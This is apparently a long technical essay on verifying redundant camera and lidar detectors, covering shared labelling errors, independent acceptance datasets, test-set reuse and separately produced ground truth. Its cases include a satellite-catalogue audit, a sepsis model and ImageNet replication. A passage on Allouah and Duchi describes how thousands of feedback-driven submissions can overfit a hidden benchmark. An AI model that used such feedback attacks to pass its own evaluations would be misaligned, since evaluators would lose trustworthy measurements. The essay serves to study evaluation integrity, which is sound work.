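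High agreement on an answer marked wrong could also mean that the answer key is wrong. If 15 models all choose option B and the key gives C, someone has to look up the law to find out whether the models share a misconception or the key contains a mistake.

A second model may not be a good reviewer of the first one's labels either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses how a model responds when another system gives it an answer. The model adopts errors at a rate equal to the other system's error rate multiplied by the average chance that the model accepts a wrong answer. It is more likely to accept a wrong answer that it already found plausible. If two systems have the same error rate, the model therefore adopts more errors from the one whose mistakes resemble its own.

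Volkov and colleagues warn of this problem in benchmarks that models help to annotate, because a high score may only mean that a model is consistent with the annotating model's training data. Their own relabelling relies partly on model suggestions. They report that trained people working with models produce better labels than either alone, which is a good reason to combine them. But if a developer later tests a similar model against those labels, the labels are not fully independent of that model.

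### The measurement that redundant channels need

None of these studies tests two redundant channels of a safety system together with the ground truth used to accept them. The image studies compare alternative models on the same photographs. The estimate of at least 540 shared errors for EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a camera channel and a lidar channel would share. They might share fewer because they receive different signals, or just as many if the labelling convention causes the errors.

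The experiment would be fairly simple. A team would train a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same original labels, have annotators relabel the test scenes from better evidence, and keep both detectors' outputs for every scene. It would then count the people whom the original labels and both detectors missed. KITTI includes lidar recordings of its street scenes, and its pedestrians already have corrected labels, so a first version would need little new annotation. A second pair of detectors, trained on the corrected labels, would show how many of the shared misses came from the original labels and how many from people who are hard for either sensor to detect.

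## What does a documented case look like?

Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, gives an unusually complete record of redundancy failing because of a shared definition. In a project that compared two public satellite catalogues, two programs agreed on seven published counts, three of which were wrong. The programs were ordinary code rather than trained networks, but Rovai traced every object behind the largest error.

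### Two programs with the same definitions

CelesTrak and the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT) each list about 70,000 artificial objects in Earth orbit. Rovai's project matched the objects in the two catalogues and counted several kinds of defect, including objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other as gone.

The project calculated every count in two ways and reported a failure if any pair of results differed. A Python program counted objects directly from the catalogue files. Separately, queries written in the SPARQL query language counted entries in a graph of 2.3 million linked facts, which an earlier script had built from the same files. Loading the graph took more than an hour, so people did not run the comparison casually, and they took its result seriously. In the run that produced the published figures, all seven pairs matched.

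However, the Python program and the script that built the graph imported their definitions from the same module. These included a list of 13 GCAT status codes that meant an object was no longer in orbit. Both treated an object with any other code as still in orbit.

This default was wrong because a GCAT record describes one phase of an object's history, and the status code gives the event that ended it. An object marked "docked" joined another one and may no longer be in orbit. GCAT's record for the Gemini 8 spacecraft ends when the spacecraft docked with another vehicle, while CelesTrak records its landing. Both programs counted this as a disagreement, although the catalogues don't contradict each other.

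There were 932 disagreements. In 640 of these, CelesTrak listed the object as no longer in orbit, and GCAT's record ended with a transition such as docking, transfer or renaming. Another 57 records ended with an explosion or a collision. Both programs used the same list and the same default, so no status code could make their outputs differ. Rovai considers this worse than N-version programming, where teams share a specification but can interpret it differently.

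A more cautious rule that treated unlisted codes as unknown would have found 208 disagreements, all of which a later check confirmed. The decision about what unlisted codes meant therefore did much more damage than the gaps in the list.

### Three wrong counts with different causes

| What the project counted | Published | First correction | After checking object histories | Cause of the original error |
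|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects that only one catalogue has as still in orbit | 932 | 261 | 220 | Both programs read unlisted codes as "in orbit" |
| Objects missing from GCAT | 900 | 622 | 622 | The project never downloaded one of GCAT's main files |
| Lost objects that CelesTrak does not flag | 1,104 | 1,094 | 1,094 | The project overlooked a CelesTrak field |

Rovai calls only the error in the 932 a common-mode failure. The 900 was too high because the file that nobody had downloaded contained 278 of the "missing" objects. This resembles a recording campaign without rain, where both channels lack the same inputs even if every definition is right. The 1,104 rested on the unstated assumption that CelesTrak could not record lost tracking, but CelesTrak had a field for this and had filled it in for ten of the objects. Comparing the programs could not have revealed these two errors either,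 because neither program had the missing file and both counted the same ten objects.

### A correction that was also wrong

No check had flagged the errors. Rovai rechecked the data because the results "felt thin", and this time read GCAT's documentation of its status codes. The first correction excluded objects whose records ended in a transition and reclassified "exploded" and "collided" as destroyed, which reduced the count from 932 to 261.

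Tesseract Academy's *An open ontology for space object catalogues* (2026), the project's public report, gives the number of genuine disagreements as 261. It warns that two implementations of the same error can agree, but repeats a new error by stating that explosions and collisions destroy the object.

Under the definitions in the *General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects* (GCAT; McDowell, 2026), an exploded object continues as a debris fragment, and an object may survive a collision. GCAT's main files hold only one record per object, so they do not show what happened next. GCAT lists a separate event catalogue that contains the later phases, but the project team had not read it.

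When Rovai added those phases, 42 of the 261 disagreements disappeared, including all 30 explosions and 12 of the 14 collisions. For 40 of the 42, GCAT listed a later phase that was still in orbit, which agreed with CelesTrak. These 40 include Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, which collided in 2009. Adding the phases also created one new disagreement, leaving 220.

Rovai treats the figure of 220 as provisional. GCAT's own summary of each object's latest phase gives 219. Rovai found a cause for every difference between the two lists, such as a re-entry that one catalogue recorded before the other, but the first correction had also seemed final until it was revised.

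### Why three new checks did not flag the second error

Before discovering the second error, Rovai had turned the lessons of the first into three automated checks. The second error was therefore a fair test of those checks, but it was only one test.

A completeness check requires every status code to have a named category. In the original version of the program, it found nine status codes without one, including "docked", "exploded" and "collided". The corrected version passed because it gave "exploded" and "collided" a category, although it was the wrong one.

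An inventory check, which compares the files GCAT lists with the files the project loaded, immediately found the missing main file. But Rovai had limited the check to the index's main catalogues section, so it did not cover the event catalogue, which was under another heading on the same page.

The remaining check groups the disagreements by what each catalogue records. After the first correction, its output table showed 44 exploded or collided objects that CelesTrak still listed as in orbit. This could have exposed the error, but the check has no rule for rejecting a result, and Rovai took the table as confirmation.

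An older check had been misleading in a similar way. A validation tool reported 3,564 defects, the sum of six of the seven published counts. This match was not evidence that the counts were right, because the tool selected the same entries in the same graph that the SPARQL queries counted, and its total would have matched even if the counts were wrong.

Rovai finally found the second error by comparing the project's treatment of the codes with GCAT's definitions line by line.

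### The corresponding parts of a learned system

| Satellite project | Freight yard |
|---|---|
| Status vocabulary and the default for unlisted codes | Labelling convention |
| Python and SPARQL programs | Camera and lidar networks |
| Comparison before publication | Acceptance test before release |
| GCAT's definitions and event catalogue | Evidence of who was really in the yard |

Object detection similarly treats any area without a box as background by default. Omitting seated people from a guideline can therefore have the same effect as instructing annotators not to label them. A more cautious approach is to mark doubtful areas as unknown, as KITTI's creators did with the label "don't care".

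Rovai's project compared the two programs only with each other, as in back-to-back testing, whereas an acceptance test for the networks usually also compares them with labels. If those labels follow the same convention as the networks, they would only add a third matching answer.

Trained networks also learn a convention less exactly than a program applies a list, so the camera and lidar networks would sometimes disagree where Rovai's programs could not. The satellite case shows in detail how this kind of failure happens, but it is a single project that involved one family of misread codes and did not use learned perception. Rovai does not say how common such failures are.

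### Asking a model for an independent check

Rovai also tested whether language models would write a more independent second program. Rovai gave three of Anthropic's Claude models the original defective code and asked for another way to calculate the disputed count. Of the five versions of the prompt, one made a neutral request, one asked for an "independent" path, one forbade sharing code, and two included GCAT's definitions of its status codes. Each model answered each version five times, producing 75 programs.

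Of these, 72 returned 932. To check whether they had reached it the same way, Rovai ran them on an artificial catalogue in which the number of objects with each combination of GCAT code and CelesTrak record was a different power of two. If three combinations had 1, 2 and 4 objects, for example, a total of 5 could come only from those with 1 and 4. The totals from 71 of the 72 programs matched those of the defective code. The other program relied on a field that the artificial catalogue left blank.

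Supplying the definitions made almost no difference, since 29 of those 30 programs returned 932. The other program stopped when it reached an undocumented code suffix in the real files. Its comments correctly explained that an exploded object continues as debris and that an object may survive a collision, but the program still put both codes in the same group as docked objects and compared that group with CelesTrak as the defective code did.

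Only one of the 75 programs would have exposed the error. Its prompt forbade code sharing but did not include the definitions, and the model added a completeness check that stopped the program and listed the unclassified codes.

An earlier version of the experiment had its own reference error. Rovai had searched the text of 30 outputs for patterns and classified all of them as inheriting the defect. But the prompt's paraphrase of the original code had removed the defect. When Rovai ran the programs, 22 returned 208, the result of the cautious rule.

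The final experiment tested only one developer's models on one task, and the models could not look anything up. Every prompt also contained the defective code, so the results can't show whether the models would have misread the definitions without it.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) found in three large Python projects that tests models write from existing code can have the same problem. The researchers inserted faults into 145 past code changes, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed but some other test could detect. A language model then wrote tests for the faulty code without access to the correct version. Depending on the project, 8 to 17 percent of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code, while only 2.4 to 4.8 percent revealed it.

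Test generators usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so in ordinary use they would repair or discard even the few tests that revealed a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests to count them. After later changes to the project, 83 to 91 percent of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced the fault. A developer who then fixes the fault sees a test fail, just as the better detector in the freight yard gets a worse score for reporting a seated driver.

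Models may write better test oracles if they do not see the code. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026), models wrote test oracles from requirements in ordinary language, without the source code or any examples. The oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program under test, although accuracy varied widely between bugs and between models. This approach can avoid copying a programmer's mistake, but it does not help if the requirement itself is wrong, as the freight yard's labelling guideline was.

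### A sepsis model and its definition of sepsis

In medicine, researchers have linked a model's disappointing results partly to the definition behind its labels, though the case involves one model rather than redundant channels. Epic Systems, a hospital software maker, sells a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test of the model's first version on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76 to 83 percent, but the Michigan team measured 63 percent. AUC is the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so guessing would achieve 50 percent.

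Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had developed the model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. But clinicians miss some cases, and those patients would probably have no billing code for sepsis, so a low risk score would count as correct.

The definition may not explain the whole gap, because the Michigan team also excluded scores that the model produced after treatment had begun. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that nonclinical labels, the use of antibiotics as an input and the model's limited ability to generalise may have contributed. Using antibiotics as an input could link the model's errors to errors in the labels, because a patient whom clinicians overlooked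 would have neither the antibiotic order that raised the score nor the intervention that marked the onset of sepsis.

Epic trained the second version on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored this version against three definitions of sepsis on 198,494 hospital visits (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Depending on the definition, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 85 to 94 percent. The AUC with Sepsis-3 was 89 percent, so it was not highest on the definition used in training. Precision was highest with Sepsis-3, but that definition also produced the most cases, which tends to raise precision.

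Wong and colleagues tested the second version in four US health systems and measured AUCs of 82 to 92 percent, close to Epic's own 83 to 86 percent. The patients and researchers were new, but the labels again followed Sepsis-3. The study's version of the definition counts a patient as a case only after clinicians have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their test therefore left out patients with sepsis who never received this care. They also warn that the model's alerts may have prompted some of the orders that made patients count as cases, which would have inflated its measured accuracy.

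## How is an independent acceptance dataset built and kept independent?

An acceptance dataset, like the data in the four-system sepsis study, can be independent in some respects but not others. Before collecting the data, a team therefore has to decide what the dataset must be independent of.

An acceptance dataset for redundant channels should be separate from the training data and share no scenes with either channel's development test set, because both teams have already acted on those test results. The people who tune the channels should not help choose or label the scenes. The new recordings should also avoid repeating earlier collection choices, such as the route, the season or the rule for which recordings to keep.

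That last kind of dependence is easy to overlook. Suppose the tractor's logger saves a recording only when at least one network reports a person. An acceptance dataset built from these recordings will contain almost no scenes in which both networks missed the only person present. Even if every scene is new, the dataset will leave out most of the channels' coincident failures because the channels' own outputs determined which scenes were saved.

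### Sampling the operating conditions

A team must define the operating conditions before it can draw a fair sample of them. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes how the certification company TÜV Austria audits machine-learning systems. It calls for a definition in three parts: how inputs arise in practice, what technical limits apply to recording them, and a sampling procedure that an outsider could repeat. For the tractor, the definition might cover all yards where the company will operate, the mounting and resolution of both sensors, and a rule for picking recording hours at random throughout a year.

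A system's score depends on how the test data are sampled. In an example from the paper, a system inspects painted metal parts, 80 percent of them blue and the rest red. If it judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly, it scores 80 percent on a random sample but 50 percent on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. A team can get both an overall score and a score for each group by sampling the groups separately and weighting the results by how often each group occurs in service.

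Splitting existing data at random is rarely enough. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector whose developers randomly divided 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. X-rays of the same patients ended up on both sides of the split, so the network could use patient features from the training data. When the developers later split the data by patient, performance fell. In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues have also found images from the same video sequence in both the training and test data.

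In the freight yard case, the team should therefore not split any recording between the training and acceptance data. It should reserve entire yards for acceptance, so that a network can't score better by having learned the background. It should also reserve recordings from a later period, so that the test includes changes in clothing, trailers and weather.

Counting frames also makes a test look larger than it is. Suppose 30,000 frames come from 100 encounters with people, each lasting 300 frames, and errors within an encounter have a correlation of 0.9. The formula used earlier for a panel of evaluators with correlated biases gives 30,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.9), or about 111 independent cases. If the channels record no failures, the team can claim a failure rate below about 3 percent, rather than the one in 10,000 that 30,000 independent frames would support.

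### Fixing the test and locking the data away

The team should settle the size of the test and the pass criteria before anyone sees a result. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that must be more than 90 percent accurate. Being right on 94 of 100 cases is not enough to pass it at the usual 5 percent significance level (p = 0.117), but being right on 188 of 200 is (p = 0.032). A team that collects the second hundred only because the first hundred fell short gives an inadequate system an extra chance to pass. Testing several requirements on the same data has a similar effect, which the team can offset by dividing the significance level among the tests.

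In its 2022 guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in radiology images, the FDA recommends fixing the definition of the reference, the scoring rules and the analysis before collecting test data. It also recommends a "firewall" between the assessment team and everyone else, especially the developers, who should receive only summary results. The assessment team logs each use of the data, including who had access, under what conditions, and the results.

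The FDA discourages reusing test cases but recognises that medical images are hard to obtain. A manufacturer that wants to reuse cases should draw them at random from a larger, growing pool, put a small fixed limit on how often each case is used, and retire cases from outdated equipment. It should also report results separately for reused and new cases. If a device does clearly better on the reused cases, its developers may have tuned it to those cases.

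### Separate development sets, then one joint run

Giving the camera and lidar teams separate development test sets makes shared weaknesses less likely, but the company can count coincident failures only by running both networks on the same scenes. If it accepts each network on a different dataset, it learns how often each one fails but not how often they fail together.

During development, each team tunes its network on its own test set, recorded on different drives from the other team's, and does not see the other team's results. Both teams then freeze their networks. An assessment team runs the two networks on a single acceptance dataset that neither development team has seen, recorded with both sensors on the same vehicle. Sharing scenes at this stage can't give the networks a common weakness, because nobody uses the results to change them.

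Suppose the joint run covers 30,000 independent scenes and each network fails on 30 of them, or one in 1,000. If the failures were independent, we would expect 0.03 coincident failures (30 × 30 / 30,000). Even one would be fairly strong evidence against independence, and three would mean that a tenth of each network's failures are shared. Two separate acceptance tests would have given each network the same score however many failures coincided.

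Zero joint failures would support a claim that the networks fail together in fewer than one in 10,000 scenes, but not the one in a million that multiplying their failure rates would give. A joint run of practical size can show that two channels are dependent, but not that they are independent enough to justify multiplication.

The FDA guidance recommends a similar joint run, in which a new device and the older device it resembles are tested on the same cases, if possible, and the areas they mark are compared, because two devices with similar accuracy may mark different structures. That comparison is meant to show that the devices behave alike, whereas a company with redundant channels hopes to find that their errors differ.

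Separate development sets leave each team with less data, and when labels are expensive, pooling the data for debugging can be the better choice, as the model of shared test suites showed. The company needs the joint run either way, and must repeat it even if it retrains only one network, since retraining can change how many of that network's failures the other one catches.

### How much harm does reuse do?

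Developers who repeatedly test on the same data may fit their models to its particular images. To measure this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, after almost ten years of intense research on both (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They drew new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions and tested a wide range of existing models on the new sets. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

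Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts. The adaptivity gap comes from fitting models to the old test images, the distribution gap from differences between the kinds of image in the old and new sets, and the rest from chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance accounts for no more than about one percentage point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. If adaptivity were the main cause, later models should have lost the most, because developers had tuned them more heavily on the old set. Instead, the ranking of models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one.

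Part of that difference came from how they matched the new images to the old. They measured each image's selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that the image fits its label, and chose new images with the same distribution of measured frequencies as the old ones. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that random error in these measurements biases the match.

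They explain it with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Suppose someone flips every coin ten times and matches the rigged coins with fair coins that landed heads every time. The matched coins have identical records, but flipping them again would reveal which ones are fair. Similarly, some of the new images had high measured frequencies only because a few annotators happened to approve them.

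When Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 annotators per image, the old images averaged 85.2 percent and the new ones 80.7, whereas the original measurements had put the new images slightly ahead. After correcting for the bias, the team estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. A freight company that matched new scenes to old ones by how clearly annotators could see each person would risk the same error. It could detect the problem by collecting new ratings after choosing the scenes, or it could skip matching and sample scenes directly from operation.

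Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of reuse more directly by training 36,000 models on five image and text tasks. In each run, they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings and compared the model that scored best on a validation set with the one that scored best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by as much as 2.8 points on a small language task. For 35 of the 40 model-task combinations, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When they tuned every model on the test set, the models' ranking stayed the same on three tasks, and one pair of nearly equal models swapped places on each of the other two.

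These results are reassuring for researchers who want to know which model is better, but a safety claim depends on the failure rate itself. A gain of 0.1 points is minor for a model with 94 percent accuracy, but it equals one case in 1,000, the entire failure rate allowed for each channel in the earlier freight-yard claim. The gain might be smaller for a more accurate network, so we can't assume the same figure applies. Fregonara and colleagues also chose settings at random, without using earlier results, and they warn that more adaptive tuning could have a larger effect. Developers who look at each scene the model gets wrong and collect training data to fix it learn far more from a test set than its overall score.

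The number of possible classes may also matter. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which reviews why reusing test data often does less harm than theory allows, cites evidence that having many classes gives some protection. A channel that reports only whether a person is present has two classes, compared with ImageNet's 1,000, so it may get less of this protection.

### How much can an assessor safely report?

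Developers can overfit to a hidden dataset through the results alone. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) demonstrated this on four collections of language-model tests. The attack submitted thousands of systems that chose at random between two models for each question, and used the feedback to build a final system by majority vote. In one version, the only feedback was whether a submission had set a new record for the overall score. In the other, the attacker received a submission's score on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them.

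On average over the four collections, the final system ranked first on the hidden data but not on fresh data in 49 percent of trials with overall scores and 95 percent with task scores. Allouah and Duchi also proved that, in the worst case, the amount of test data needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit set by the number of submissions.

The attacks do not show how often ordinary development runs into this problem. Three of them each involved submitting 32,768 networks, which two perception teams will not do by hand, though an automated tuning program could. Still, an acceptance report that lists results by weather, distance, lighting and posture gives developers much more to tune against than a pass or fail.

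*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure called Thresholdout that limits this information. A developer submits a measure, such as a network's accuracy, and the procedure compares its values on the training data and the hidden data. If the two are close, the developer receives only a confirmation. Otherwise, the developer receives the hidden-data value with random noise added. Developers can then reuse the hidden data for a very large number of tests, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. The guarantee assumes that the hidden data represent the conditions of use, so it offers no protection if they, too, lack rain.

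Dwork and colleagues also show why short answers are safer. If developers receive only pass-or-fail results, there are at most 2^k possible sequences after k results, and each leads to one next version of the system. The assessor can therefore allow for every sequence in advance. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies this approach to AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and test the changes on one benchmark. Its method returns only decisions and divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of decisions.

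The same reasoning gives the number of scenes the freight company would need. Suppose it wants 95 percent confidence that the networks fail together in fewer than one in 10,000 scenes, and a pair passes only if it has no coincident failures.

| How the company uses acceptance data | Scenes in each dataset | Total scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Up to five attempts, with a new dataset each time | 46,000 | up to 230,000 |
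| Up to five attempts on one dataset, stopping at the first pass | 46,000 | 46,000 |
| Ten successive versions on one dataset, continuing after a pass or a fail | 99,000 | 99,000 |

Several attempts require a stricter test, even with new data each time. Otherwise, a pair with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck on each attempt would have a 23 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Reusing one dataset does not require an even stricter test if the company stops at the first pass, because the only possible result before each new attempt is that all earlier ones failed. The third version would therefore be the same whichever scenes had caused the first two to fail.

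These savings disappear if developers learn anything else, but withholding the details of a failure is hard to defend in safety work. If both networks miss a child, engineers need to see the recording. Once they do, the whole dataset becomes a development test set. Removing only the failed scenes would not fix this, because the previous version already passed the remaining scenes and a slightly modified version probably would too. A company should therefore expect to need a reserve dataset after a failed joint run.

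### Withheld data in practice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face-recognition software in 2006 on images that its developers had not seen. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Patrick Grother of NIST calls withheld databases the gold standard because they leave fewer opportunities to cheat.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) gives the rules of this NIST test. Developers send finished software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers. NIST provides no training images, and the software may not adapt to the test images or contact a server. Before the full test, NIST runs the software on images that need not resemble the test images, to check that it produces the same outputs as it did for the developer.

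Developers may submit once every four months, partly to slow tuning to the test data, and NIST has kept this interval in the programme's successor. At that rate, a developer gets 15 results in five years. Each result gives error rates for different groups of people and types of image, so much of the data's protection comes from the limit on submissions.

A medical competition came closer to the two-stage design. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US image collection, to score the severity of COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In the validation phase, participants submitted software and saw its scores on 197 hidden X-rays. In the test phase, the organisers ran nine final algorithms on 814 other X-rays and released no results until the end. People who had helped organise the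 contest, seen test data in advance or labelled test cases could not compete.

Because all nine algorithms processed the same X-rays, the organisers could measure how closely their outputs agreed and test combinations of them. Two features of this setup would need to change for verifying redundant channels. All participants received feedback on the same 197 validation cases, so tuning to those cases could have given their algorithms the same weaknesses. Each participant could also enter three algorithms in the test phase and keep only the best result, which introduces a small degree of selection on the test data.

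MIDRC's wider practice shows that balancing a dataset can make it less independent. According to *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (2023), the centre withholds about 20 percent of incoming data for evaluating algorithms. It keeps all of a patient's images in the same part and balances the public and withheld parts by hospital, age, sex, race and other characteristics. This makes the two parts similar, but both then contain patients from the same hospitals. A network that had learned the peculiarities of one hospital's equipment could still score better on the test because of them.

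### Cost and rare events

Labelling 30,000 images at three minutes each would take 1,500 hours. Finding 30,000 independent encounters could take longer, since one instrumented vehicle recording 50 a day would need 600 days. Some labelled data also goes unused. For the COVID-19 contest, radiologists scored 1,267 validation and test X-rays three times each, and the organisers then dropped 256 of them to get the mix of patients and severity they wanted.

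Rare events are the main reason random sampling requires so many scenes. If one scene in 10,000 contains a person on the ground, a random sample of 30,000 has about three. The company could instead stage 300 such scenes. If at least one network detects the person in each of them, the company can claim with 95 percent confidence that both networks miss the same person in fewer than 1 percent of such scenes. Since these scenes occur once in 10,000, they would then add at most one in a million to the joint failure rate. Showing this directly would take about three million random scenes.

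The calculation depends on knowing how often people are on the ground. If the true frequency is one in 1,000, the limit is ten times higher. The staged scenes also have to resemble real ones. Schweighofer and colleagues have seen developers imitate difficult operating conditions by applying filters to ordinary images, so neither training nor testing included the real conditions.

The FDA accepts enriching a test set with cases that clinicians find difficult, but not with cases chosen by how the device performed on them. It suggests reporting results for the enriched set alongside results for consecutive, unselected cases, which can include situations nobody thought to add. Balancing a dataset does not solve a shortage of rare cases either. MIDRC tested its balancing method on 5,000 patients, with 9,072 possible combinations of characteristics to balance. The method did no better than a random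 split for the 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

### Fresh scenes, old convention

All these precautions concern the scenes and who has access to them. Recht and colleagues reused ImageNet's labelling instructions because they wanted to reproduce the original test. Their new images could therefore reveal overfitting to the old images, but not a mistake in the instructions.

The COVID-19 contest had a similar limit because the same pool of 22 radiologists labelled the training, validation and test X-rays. To join the pool, each radiologist had to score ten X-rays in reasonable agreement with one experienced specialist. This makes the scores more consistent, but if that specialist tended to underrate a certain pattern, the screening would favour radiologists who did the same. An algorithm could then learn to underrate the pattern from the training labels and be marked correct for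 doing so on test X-rays that no participant had seen.

The freight company's guideline would carry over to new scenes in the same way, along with any mistake in it. The company can at least keep the raw recordings from both sensors and the outputs of both networks. If it discovered a mistake later, it could then relabel the 30,000 scenes and recount the coincident failures without recording for another 600 days.

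## How can ground truth be produced separately?

Relabelling the freight company's 30,000 acceptance scenes helps only if the new labels don't contain the same mistake as the old ones. A label depends on who wrote it, which guideline they followed and what evidence they could see. Methods for producing a second reference differ in which of these they change.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reserves the term "ground truth" for a perfect description of the world. Engineers test against a reference, which only has to be closer to the truth than the system under test. A second reference could expose errors in the first even if it were less accurate, as long as the two are wrong on different scenes.

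| Second reference | Errors it can expose | Errors that remain | Would it reveal the people on the ground? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New team, same guideline | Slips by individual annotators | Mistakes in the guideline; people not visible in the recordings | No |
| New team, guideline written from the hazards | Slips and bad definitions | Hazards nobody thought of; people not visible in the recordings | Yes, if they are visible |
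| Satellite receivers worn by staff | Missed people in any posture; wrong positions | People without receivers; poor signal near trailers and buildings | Yes, if they wear one |
| Roadside or aerial cameras | People hidden from the tractor | People under trailers or roofs; mistakes in the guideline used for the footage | Only if that guideline includes them |
| Later outcomes | Errors that every observer made at the time | Misses that had no consequences | Only after an accident or a report |
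| Staged scenes | Misses of people known to be there | Situations nobody staged | Yes, if someone stages them |
| Simulated scenes | Misses of people known to be there | Unrealistic sensor data; figures the simulator lacks | Yes, if it includes seated and lying figures |

### New annotators and adjudication

If annotators who follow the same guideline discuss their disagreements, they can correct more errors than a vote would.

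Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared independent grading with consensus for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that doctors grade from photographs of the back of the eye. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs independently, then discussed every photograph on which they disagreed until they reached a consensus. The consensus grade was moderate or worse for 210 photographs. Individual specialists had recognised 74 to 82 percent of these, and a majority vote of their independent grades identified 88 percent. In 22 of the 25 photographs the vote missed, the majority had seen no disease.

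The better reference also changed how much a model appeared to improve. An older model had an AUC of 95.2 percent against the majority vote and 94.2 percent against the consensus, while an improved model reached 98.6 percent against both. Developers who relied on the vote would have measured an improvement of 3.4 points instead of 4.4.

The discussions also showed that the specialists had applied different rules for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that diabetes can cause. Graders look for it indirectly, by checking for fatty deposits near the centre, and some of the specialists had accepted deposits up to twice as far away as the protocol allowed. They regraded the affected photographs, but Krause and colleagues had used the wider limit for their tuning set and the narrower one for their validation set, so two adjudicated datasets in the same study followed different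 rules.

That difference became apparent because the specialists were not all using the same rule. In the freight yard, every annotator would leave out the seated driver, so they would have no disagreement to discuss. Krause and colleagues' specialists likewise never discussed photographs on which all three had agreed.

A new panel is not necessarily more accurate than the old one. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) describes a study in which 51 high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without advice from a deliberately imperfect network. The network was trained on labels from the public repository that supplied the X-rays. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4 to 65.3 percent with the advice. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the same X-rays and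 placed 23 of the 50 in the scale's doubtful grade. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, an increase that could have been due to chance.

One would expect this if the network and the repository shared errors, but the evidence is weak. With 27 images left, even a real benefit would be hard to detect. The panel members also agreed poorly before their discussion, with a kappa of 0.18 on the full scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their grades were higher on average than the repository's, so they may simply have been stricter. Baltay and colleagues describe their panel as a competing reference and don't claim it is better.

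*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) cites a breast pathology study in which an AI system's measured accuracy depended heavily on who sat on the reference panel. A company that relabels its data should therefore choose the panel members before it knows how the networks score against each candidate's labels.

### A guideline written from the hazards

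The old guideline was meant for predicting where people would walk. A hazard analysis, a systematic study of how a system could hurt someone, instead identifies the people the tractor could hit, including a driver eating lunch against a wheel, a mechanic under an axle and a child who has wandered in. Annotators who follow a guideline based on this analysis will mark every such person they can see.

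The writers of the new guideline should work from the hazard analysis without consulting the old guideline, or they may copy its exclusions. The annotators should not see the old labels either. Penquitt and colleagues tested how much suggestions influence annotators by showing some a proposed class for each object and others none. For kitchen objects in COCO, the proposal raised the share of answers that matched it by about 17 percentage points. They found no such effect in KITTI's street scenes, so the risk seems greatest when objects are hard to tell apart.

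Annotators who label images from scratch still miss some objects. Penquitt and colleagues told their annotators to mark every object that might belong to a class, including doubtful and partly hidden ones, and put each image through three rounds of marking. Experts then searched a random sample for objects they had missed. In KITTI, the share of visible objects without a label had fallen from 41.5 to 11.6 percent. The KITTI figures include objects in areas that the dataset's creators had deliberately skipped. In Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, the share had fallen from 11.1 to 3.8 percent.

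The KAIST pedestrian dataset is an example of relabelling data for a pair of sensors. It contains matched colour and thermal images recorded from a car, with one set of labels for both. The original test labels omitted many pedestrians, and other researchers later published corrected ones. *Generalization ability of region proposal networks for multispectral person detection* (2019) counted about 10 percent more labels in the corrected version of the standard test subset.

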